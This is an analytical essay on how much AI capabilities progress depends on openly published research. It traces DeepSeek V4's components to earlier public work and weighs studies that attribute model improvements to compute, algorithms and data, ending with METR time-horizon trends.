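The table traces V4's main parts to early public sources. Where DeepSeek cites a later edition of a paper, the table gives the year of the first public version.

| Part | What it does | Year | Origin | Public before DeepSeek used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lets each token draw information from other tokens | 2017 | Google | Yes |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory by sharing stored information between parallel attention steps | 2019 | Google | Yes |
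| Compressed sparse attention | Merges stored tokens into blocks and reads only the most relevant blocks | 2026 | DeepSeek | No, new in V4 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady size | 2019 | University of Edinburgh | Yes |
| Rotary position encoding (RoPE) | Marks a token's position by rotating the numbers that represent it | 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company | Yes |
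| SwiGLU | Lets one signal control how much of another passes through | 2020 | Google | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token through a few of many sub-networks | 1991; modern form 2017 | Universities; Google | Yes |
| Hyper-connections | Carry several parallel signals from layer to layer | 2024 | ByteDance | Yes |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several tokens ahead | 2020 | Microsoft and universities | Yes |
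| AdamW | Sets the size of each weight's change during training | 2017 | University of Freiburg | Yes |
| Muon | Balances the changes across a whole layer | 2024 | Independent researchers | Yes |
| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | Strengthens answers that score above the average of a group | 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own |
| On-policy distillation | Trains a model on its own answers, with teacher models as a guide | 2023 | Tsinghua University and Microsoft | Yes |

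Eleven of the thirteen parts came from outside DeepSeek. Companies produced five of these on their own, universities two and independent researchers one, while the other three have mixed origins. These counts depend on how far back each part is traced. The Transformer came from Google, but it relies on attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2014 while at universities.

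The two parts DeepSeek developed itself also build on published work. GRPO is a simpler version of proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI published in 2017. OpenAI's method usually needs a second network to estimate how good an answer should be. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average score replaces that estimate. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Compressed sparse attention is more original, but its last step is the multi-query attention that Google published in 2019.

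DeepSeek still had to do a lot of work to use an idea it borrowed from ByteDance. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a single running signal. ByteDance's researchers proposed carrying several signals side by side and letting the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. It solved this by allowing only mixing matrices with no negative entries, in which every row and every column adds up to 1, so that mixing cannot amplify the signal. It also had to write special code to keep the extra training time small. A rival that read only ByteDance's paper would not have had these fixes, but DeepSeek has now published them too.

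Recently published ideas can still save a lot of computing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later DeepSeek model based on YOCO, a design published in 2024 by Microsoft and Tsinghua University. In YOCO, the upper half of the network reuses information that the lower half has stored. DeepSeek adapted this to avoid nearly half the computation needed to read a long prompt, and reports that performance stayed about the same.

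The table leaves out training data, which may matter as much as anything it lists. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash's later training used no new algorithm and that the changes were in how it produced data and practice tasks. It also credits better data for part of the model's efficiency. A list of borrowed methods can therefore make a model look more like a product of open science than it is.

### The Transformer

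Eight researchers at Google published the Transformer in June 2017, as a design for machine translation. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens, and then mixes their values according to how well they match:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. Earlier language networks mostly processed text one token at a time, but a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

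Rivals could use the design straight away. In January 2018, another group at Google published a version that keeps only the half of the network that writes text and is trained to predict the next token. OpenAI used this version for its first GPT model in June 2018, a year after the original paper, and later for GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI, which later stopped describing its models, therefore based its main product line on two publications by a competitor.

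The same design has a weakness that other people have worked on ever since. As a Transformer generates text, it has to store the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, and this store grows with the length of the text. A model normally runs many attention steps, or heads, in parallel, each with its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, an idea from Google, all the heads share one set. V4 combines this with DeepSeek's compression, and neither alone would have shrunk the store as much as the two do together. For a text of a million tokens, it is about 2 per cent of the size a common design would need.

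### Muon

Eight of the eleven borrowed parts in V4 date from 2021 or earlier, when the large American labs published most of their methods. Muon is a better test of whether open research still matters, because it appeared well after those labs had begun to publish less.

Muon is an optimiser, the procedure that sets how a model's weights change after each batch of training data. Jordan, Jin and colleagues released it as free code with a blog post (*Muon*, 2024). AdamW, the usual choice, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the change so that a few strong directions do not dominate the weaker ones. If the proposed change is M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths of the different directions (the singular values), Muon replaces M with something close to UVᵀ, in which every strength is 1.

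Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a cheap calculation instead. Each repetition changes a singular value x as follows:

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two. The three coefficients come from the public code, and DeepSeek used the same ones for the first eight of V4's ten steps, which makes the method's origin unusually easy to recognise. Those eight steps leave most values between about 0.7 and 1.2, and DeepSeek added two more with different coefficients to bring them very close to 1.

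Muon itself builds on earlier published work. Around 1970, mathematicians published the iteration that underlies it, and in 2018 Google researchers published Shampoo, an optimiser that also works on whole matrices. *NorMuon* (2025), which proposes an improvement to Muon, explains that Shampoo and a 2024 successor saw limited use in large training runs because they need a lot of extra memory and communication between chips.

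Jordan and colleagues claimed that Muon learned over 30 per cent more from the same data than AdamW, with less than 3 per cent more running time. But their published comparison used a model with 124 million parameters, and many training tricks that help small models do nothing for large ones. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, tested Muon at a larger scale and published the results and its code in February 2025. Moonshot had added weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights at every step, and rescaled the updates so that settings chosen for AdamW would still work. Jianlin Su, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier invented RoPE at a different company.

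In July 2025, Moonshot released a model with a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the model in the original comparison. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the company trained it with Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. To achieve this, it had to add QK-Clip, which limits the attention scores to keep them from growing out of control. The design also borrowed from a competitor. *Kimi K2* describes the model's attention as similar to that of DeepSeek's previous model.

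DeepSeek then used Muon to train most of V4, along with Moonshot's weight decay and rescaling. It left out QK-Clip because V4 already normalises its queries and keys, which prevents the same problem. For V4.1-Flash, it applied Muon separately to each attention head and found that this worked better. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites GLM 5 and Kimi K3, two models from rival companies, as further evidence for the change.

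Within about two years, Muon, a method from a group of independent researchers, had passed through several companies, some of which improved it and published their improvements. Open science is supposed to work this way, and it still did after the large American labs had begun to withdraw from it. It is unknown whether the closed labs gained anything from Muon. One of them may already have had something as good in 2023, in which case the open researchers spent their time rediscovering it.

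Companies that release their weights have continued to borrow from one another. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes K3's version of mixture of experts as essentially the same as the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. For K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, Moonshot replaced the attention method in 24 of the model's 93 layers with one that DeepSeek had published in 2025. The other 69 layers use a method that Moonshot developed, which GLM-5.3-Flash also uses, along with two of DeepSeek's.

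### PyTorch and other shared code

AI researchers share software as well as ideas, and nearly all of them depend on a few free programs. The best known is PyTorch, which Facebook (now Meta) released in 2017. A researcher describes how a network turns its inputs into outputs, and PyTorch works out how a change to each weight would affect the error and runs the calculations on graphics chips. Without such a tool, every group would have to write this code itself and check it again whenever the design changed.

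DeepSeek relies on PyTorch even for its models' most unusual features. V4's design would have required hundreds of small PyTorch operations, so its engineers used another free tool, TileLang, to replace most of them with fewer, faster programs. To find results that the system could recompute with little work instead of keeping in memory, they used a part of PyTorch that traces a network's calculations. DeepSeek has released some of its own code in return. One program lets chips exchange data while they compute, and runs typical workloads 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as strong alternatives.

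It is hard to measure how much PyTorch has sped up research. When OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard framework in January 2020, it said the switch had cut the time needed to try out an idea in generative modelling from weeks to days. But the main alternatives, such as Google's TensorFlow, were also free, so this figure compares open tools with each other. Estimating what shared code contributes would require a comparison with labs that had to write their own.

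A public contest gives a better idea of how quickly people can improve shared code. Participants try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that this took 45 minutes in early 2024, using code that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had made public. Contestants had cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds by that autumn, about 19 times as fast as the starting point. Muon came out of this contest, and its creators report that it improved the record by a factor of 1.35. Many of the later improvements appear only in the shared code.

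The contest is a favourable case for openness because everyone has the same target, a run takes minutes, and anyone can check a claimed record by running the code. Some of the gains are also specific to a very small model. Nobody ran the same contest with the code kept secret, so a single well-funded team might have done as well.

Shared code is strong evidence that capabilities research grew out of open work, but much weaker evidence that the labs' retreat from publishing slowed it. A lab can stop publishing its methods and still use PyTorch, as can all its rivals, but it keeps its improvements to such tools private. If several closed labs have each written a program like DeepSeek's for overlapping communication and computation, most of that work was duplicated. Closed tools can also hinder research. DeepSeek wanted a token to get exactly the same result wherever it sits in a batch, which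 makes faults easier to track down. Nvidia's proprietary library for multiplying matrices could not guarantee this, so DeepSeek replaced it with its own library, which it has made public.

### The largest documented models of 2023

DeepSeek might be unusual in how much it borrows. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) looked at a wider group of models. The study took a list of 26 innovations from a survey of language models and traced each one to its earliest publication. The list includes the Transformer, RoPE, SwiGLU, mixture of experts and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The study then checked which of these innovations appeared in the ten language models with the most training compute, among models their developers had documented by June 2023.

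Google, not counting DeepMind, had produced 14 of the 26 innovations, and the ten models used them 55 times. OpenAI's five innovations had 19 uses, all by other companies, since OpenAI had built none of the ten models. Meta's three had 13. Google's main labs had built only PaLM, which could have used each of their 14 innovations at most once, so at least 41 of the 55 uses were in models from other developers. Three of those models came from DeepMind, which has the same parent company, and three more came from the Chinese companies Baidu, Huawei and Inspur. Before the retreat had gone very far, the developers of the largest models were routinely using one another's published ideas.

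These figures describe the past and leave out two important groups. Because the study was about companies, it excluded innovations whose authors were all academics, such as the Adam optimiser, from which AdamW derives. The figures therefore can't be used to compare the contributions of universities and industry. The study also excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, because their developers had not published enough about which innovations they used. These models were among the most capable of the time, and they matter most for judging what secretive labs need from open science.

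Cottier and colleagues also warn that their choices of innovations and models were somewhat arbitrary. If they had left out the practice of giving a model examples in its prompt, OpenAI and Meta would have swapped places. Counting uses also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. And because the list included only published innovations, the study would have missed any valuable technique that a company used without ever describing it, so this method will always overstate how much progress depended on open publication.

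### Use and need

A lab that used a published idea might still have found it alone or managed with something else.

Moonshot left RoPE out of K3 and gave the model no explicit position encoding, although RoPE appears in V4 and many other recent models and most people would probably have called it essential. The test was a large one, since Kimi (2026) presented K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek and Moonshot also found different ways to stop attention scores from growing out of control and to improve the signal that runs between layers.

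Labs also tend to find similar things at about the same time. Cottier and colleagues had trouble deciding who first moved normalisation earlier in each Transformer layer. The survey they worked from credited one paper, but the developers of a large model that used the technique cited two others, and one of those cited an older paper on computer vision. If several groups arrive at an idea within a year or two, secrecy at any one of them delays the idea's spread by months but doesn't keep it from the field.

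This argument is more convincing for any one part than for all of them together. Suppose a lab had a 90 per cent chance of finding each of V4's eleven borrowed parts, or a substitute for it, in time. If the chances were independent, the lab would have all eleven only 31 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent is invented, and a model can do without some of its parts, but a lab working alone would probably have ended up with a worse model or a later one. Ideas as important as the Transformer are also rare. Google had one of the largest AI research groups in the world in 2017, and OpenAI, then less than two years old, might not have come up with the same design soon afterwards.

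Nobody outside the closed labs can trace the parts of their models in the same way. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 confirms the use of a Transformer but none of the other parts in the table. Outsiders can't tell whether a closed lab has replaced every part of the 2017 design with its own inventions or copied its improvements from DeepSeek's reports. V4 is an uncertain guide to GPT-4's successors, because developers that publish a lot may also borrow more than secretive ones.

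## Measuring the shares of computing power and ideas in progress

Tracing ideas through a model's design shows where they came from, but not how much they contributed to progress. The labs have also bought far more computing power. The larger the share of progress that comes from compute, the less a lab should lose when other labs stop publishing. In the earlier example of five secretive labs that each miss 64 per cent of the ideas, progress slows by 32 per cent if ideas account for half of it, but by only about 6 per cent if they account for a tenth.

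Researchers usually measure a better method by the compute it saves. A method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute triples a model's *effective compute*, which is its training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. *Algorithmic progress* is the improvement in methods that produces these savings, and most estimates of it include gains from better training data.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while training compute grew about a million-fold. The study attributes 5 to 40 per cent of the improvement to algorithms and the rest to compute. With these shares, the five secretive labs would progress between 3 and 26 per cent more slowly.

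Anson Ho has since become less confident in the estimate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post for the research institute Epoch AI, he discusses an objection from Parker Whitfill. The 2024 study assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any one time. Because some labs have better methods than others, the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than the study found. Ho calls this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The assumption is a particular problem for a study of secrecy, because secrecy is one reason labs' methods differ.

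### Compute, period and developer

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allow for differences between developers. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

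Here y is the model's score, adjusted so that pure guessing earns zero. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50 per cent, 1 for 73 per cent and 2 for 88 per cent. Log-odds suit test scores because a model that already scores 90 per cent has little room to improve. The terms on the right divide the score into parts:

- β₀ is a constant, the same for every model.
- C is training compute, calculated as six operations per parameter per token. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a model from 50 to 69 per cent.
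- δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in. It measures how much better models became, on average, for the same compute.
- ν depends on the developer. It measures how much better one company's models are than those of small developers, given their compute and release date.
- ε is whatever remains, such as an unusually good or bad training run.

Dividing an effect by β and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. For the last period, δ is 0.69 and 10^(0.69/0.79) is 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the average model of late 2024. The developer effects vary more widely, by up to a factor of 61. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the small developers, but the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to establish any advantage.

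Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. It seems to matter much more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to compute, mainly because the compute behind the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold. They found a similar pattern on a mathematics test.

Methods matter more for smaller models. Among the ten major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell about 50-fold. Shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally to that fall. An organisation with a modest budget therefore seems to depend more on good methods than a frontier lab does.

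### From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5

The top score rose from 30.2 per cent in the first period, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6 per cent in the last, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. The middle column of the table shows how Mertens and colleagues divide this increase and gives the compute equivalent of each part. The last column repeats the calculation with the same coefficients but a lower figure for GPT-4.5's compute.

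| | Published estimate | GPT-4.5 at 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | +2.9 (5,000 times) | +2.0 (about 300 times) |
| Shared progress | +0.7 (7.5 times) | +0.7 (7.5 times) |
| Developer | +0.3 (2.2 times) | +0.3 (2.2 times) |
| Model-specific | −1.3 (a 45th) | −0.4 (a third) |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 | +2.5 |

In the published estimate, compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise. If secrecy had removed all the shared progress, the rise would have been 0.7 smaller, a loss of just over a quarter. That is roughly the most the labs could have lost in two years, assuming that all of the shared term and none of the developer term came from publications.

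The published estimate also makes GPT-4.5 look very inefficient, because the model scored far below what the equation predicts from its compute, date and developer. It may really have performed poorly, but the compute figure is probably wrong. OpenAI has not disclosed it, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 chips running for 165 days at full 16-bit speed would perform only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Mid-range values and ordinary speeds give between 2 and 3 × 10²⁶. With this lower figure, scale is still the largest part of the gain, but GPT-4.5 no longer looks so inefficient.

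Mertens and colleagues anticipated doubts about the outside estimates, so they repeated their analysis without those estimates. In this version, the top model is DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2 per cent, and scale contributes 1.5. The table for this comparison contains an error. It gives a total rise of 2.5, but its parts add up to 1.2 and the two scores imply a rise of 1.8.

The study's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also looks too high. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek's report that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Even at full speed, the chips could not have done a third of that work in that time. Mertens and colleagues probably counted all the model's parameters instead of only those active for each token. At ordinary speeds the run would come to roughly 4 or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and scale would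 contribute only 0.5 to 0.7 of the 1.8. Some people doubt DeepSeek's reported hours, but if the hours are about right, most of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 came from something other than compute. The mistake would also help explain why DeepSeek appears to be the least efficient of the ten major developers.

Starting from Llama 2 70B exaggerates the growth in compute as well. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months before Llama 2, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times as much as Llama 2 70B. If the lower figure for GPT-4.5 is right, compute grew perhaps 25-fold at most from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

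### What "shared progress" includes

A lab can improve by reading a rival's paper, hiring one of the rival's researchers or finding the same method independently. If most labs improve in the same period, the equation counts the gain as shared progress, even if each lab found the method itself and kept it secret. A published method that only one company adopts would appear in the developer or model-specific part. The 7.5-fold gain therefore doesn't measure how much labs learned from one another. Some of it may not be real progress, because developers can tune their models to do well on popular tests.

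The data also come mostly from the open part of the field. Mertens and colleagues took most of their models from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, where 770 of the entries derive from just 211 base models. The developers of these models could read one another's papers and often start from one another's weights, so their experience is weak evidence of what happens among labs that do neither.

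The size of the shared gain depends heavily on which models are included. Applying the same conversion to the study's other regressions gives a 2.2-fold gain for the ten major developers, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain, and about a 50-fold gain for the larger half of their models. Compute also matters less among those larger models, with a β of 0.47 instead of 0.79. If that value applies to the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 used 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, scale contributes about 1.2 and shared progress about 0.8. This regression has only 61 models, so neither number is precise, but together they cast doubt on the claim that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance.

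Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The study had no data on the compute they use while answering. When these models are included, progress at the frontier appears less dependent on scale, though scale remains the largest factor.

### Growth in training compute

How much labs can rely on scale also depends on how fast their compute grows. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a figure of 5-fold a year for the largest training runs. At these rates, a lab that missed a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency could make it up with 15 to 17 months of compute growth. That is a long delay for a lab with competitors, and their compute would be growing too.

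The most capable models did not always use the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the earlier trend, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer.

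Epoch attributes this to OpenAI having found better ways to train a model after its initial training on text. With these reasoning methods, a lab could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training compute. In Epoch's example, a company that had spent $200 million on initial training and $2 million on later training could cut its initial training spending to $20 million. The tenfold saving is approximate and varies with the test, but it is larger than all the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found in their main sample. Missing one idea of this size could therefore set a lab back more than missing two years of ordinary improvements.

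### Ideas that made scale worthwhile

Much of compute's value could also come from earlier ideas. The Transformer can't appear as shared progress in a study that begins in late 2022, because nearly every model in the study already used it. Its benefits are instead counted in the constant and in β, the return to extra compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure such benefits by training small models with and without particular improvements and comparing the compute they needed. Most of the changes made to the Transformer after 2017 saved less than half of the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the older type of network, but combining the changes in one model gave only a 7.9-fold one.

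The older type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads text one token at a time. The Transformer's advantage over it grew with compute. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls with compute C in proportion to C^(−a) for an LSTM and C^(−b) for a Transformer, where b is larger than a. The factor by which switching reduces the compute needed then grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and estimated a 352-fold efficiency gain from LSTMs to early Transformers.

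Another gain that depends on scale came from changing the balance between model size and training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for using most of any additional compute to train a bigger model. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla to test a different rule, in which parameters and data grow equally, so that a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much data. Later research traced OpenAI's error partly to experiments on models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the new rule made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute, assuming that developers had followed the old one. Because both companies published their work, the whole field learned of OpenAI's mistake. If DeepMind had kept its result secret, other labs might have kept wasting most of their training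 compute until they found the mistake themselves.

The other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing account for 88 per cent of this gain, measured in logarithms. At 4.1-fold annual growth in compute, a lab would need about five years to make up for missing both ideas, but only eight months to make up for missing everything else. A lab that missed the Transformer would probably have found some other improvement on the LSTM within five years. Still, how much secrecy slows progress seems to depend much more on whether labs withhold the rare large idea than on how many small ones they withhold.

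Epoch AI notes that the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude to reach the compute of the 2023 models. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than Transformers, and better tuning might have improved the LSTM results. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the scaling exponents by 25 per cent and found that the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain. But they did not test better data or anything discovered after 2023.

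If the result holds, algorithmic progress can appear to continue without new ideas. A series of ever-larger Transformers of the same design would seem to become about 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but would show no progress when compared with an earlier Transformer. Labs could therefore stop learning from one another and still appear to be improving their methods quickly.

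Sanderson and colleagues sorted individual ideas by whether they need scale to be useful. They first used published results to estimate how much compute each idea saves, then tested most of the ideas on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A value of 2 in the table means the method needs half as much compute to reach the same performance, and a value below 1 means it needs more.

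| Method | From published results | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |

Sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones, made both models worse, but it hurt the larger one much less. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the most valuable ideas tend to need a lot of compute. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because they compared two small models and stopped every run after 50,000 steps, long before training was complete.

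Even so, if the pattern holds for much larger models, a university can publish a valuable idea without being able to show that it works. A frontier lab can test the idea at full scale and keep the result secret. Other labs must then pay to repeat the test, or they may wrongly reject the idea after a smaller test.

Mertens and colleagues checked whether new methods had raised the return to compute over the period they studied. Their estimates of β rose from 0.64 in the first part of the period to 0.80 in the last, but the change was not statistically significant. Most of the published ideas that made scale worthwhile may have come before that period, or the data may be too noisy to show an effect.

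### Better data

Better training data could explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of publicly available training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Because the experiment used only public data and recipes, any lab could have made these gains without knowing its rivals' secrets.

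Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research matters little. They think it mainly made much larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A test on small models would miss most of that benefit. In a regression like the one by Mertens and colleagues, the benefit would appear as growth in compute.

Data may also be easier to replace than ideas. Labs can buy it from outside companies, and *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. But frontier labs rarely describe how they filter or generate their data, so rivals may have to repeat much of this work.

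Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, likewise credits data with most past gains but sees signs that other methods are becoming more important, including reinforcement learning, the optimiser Muon and a more efficient form of attention from DeepSeek. Most of the evidence from Mertens and colleagues comes from 2022 to 2024, when companies relied largely on bigger models and more data. If Millidge is right, secrecy about methods would hold back research more now than it did then.

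### Experiments as a substitute for publication

A lab that can't read about a rival's results can try to reproduce them with its own experiments, and the labs spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that only 9.6 per cent of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The figures rely on press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors, and on Epoch's estimates of what each run cost.

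Mertens and colleagues count only the compute used to train each model, not the compute labs use to work out how to train it. If OpenAI repeated hundreds of experiments that Google had already done, GPT-4.5 would look just as efficient in the regression. The main cost of secrecy could be in this research compute, even if training compute explains nearly all the differences between finished models.

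The potential saving is large. Suppose a lab has $1 billion for research compute and spends $100 million of it on its final run. If its rivals' results made half of the other $900 million unnecessary, the lab could afford a final run 5.5 times as large, which is about how much the largest runs grow in a year. The figure of one half is invented. A larger run would also need larger experiments to prepare for it, so the lab could not spend all of the savings on the final run.

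Companies behind the frontier offer a partial test. They can learn from the leaders which methods work, so they should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their compute for final runs. Denain and Wu calculated this share for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. It was 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent for OpenAI. MiniMax's share fits the prediction, but it falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it can't show how much followers save. They may also spend what they save on other experiments.

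Repeating older work has become much cheaper relative to labs' budgets. By December 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though this includes the cost of serving customers. A frontier lab can now easily test any published or rumoured method at the scale of a 2023 model.

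But even OpenAI has had to choose between experiments. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI built GPT-5 by applying its new reasoning methods to a model smaller than GPT-4.5, partly because it lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply them to one that large. If so, results from a rival that had already tried these methods on a larger model would have been valuable to one of the best-funded labs in the world.

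Researchers can also test only the ideas that somebody has had. The larger of the two original Transformers took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, roughly 1/14,000 of what GPT-3 took three years later. Several companies could have afforded that in 2017, but Google's researchers came up with the design.

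## Capability trends before and after the labs stopped publishing details

The two best-known measures of AI capability both rose faster in 2024 and 2025 than before. If labs publishing less had slowed capabilities research, models might instead have improved more slowly after 2020, or after OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in March 2023. But neither measure is precise enough to rule out a substantial slowdown from secrecy, and much else about AI research changed in the same years.

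### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task on which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them, runs the model on each task six times, and fits a curve to the results:

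P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly P falls as t increases. The horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half. It measures the difficulty of tasks, and the model usually works several times faster than a person. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

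The series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, so it covers the years before and after the labs stopped publishing details. In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 recent models. The table shows how long the best models' time horizon took to double, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with confidence intervals where METR gives them.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
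|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days (with old results for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon has doubled faster since the labs became secretive. However, the early trend depends heavily on GPT-4 and on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the only models in the set from before 2023.

GPT-4 is a natural dividing point, and the old tasks allow a like-for-like comparison. On those tasks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 9 seconds for GPT-3 in May 2020, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The horizon therefore doubled every 197 days before GPT-4 and every 172 days after it. But METR's interval for GPT-4 runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. At the low end, the doubling time would have fallen from 251 days to 144 after GPT-4, while at the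 high end it would have risen from 167 days to 205, which would mean progress slowed.

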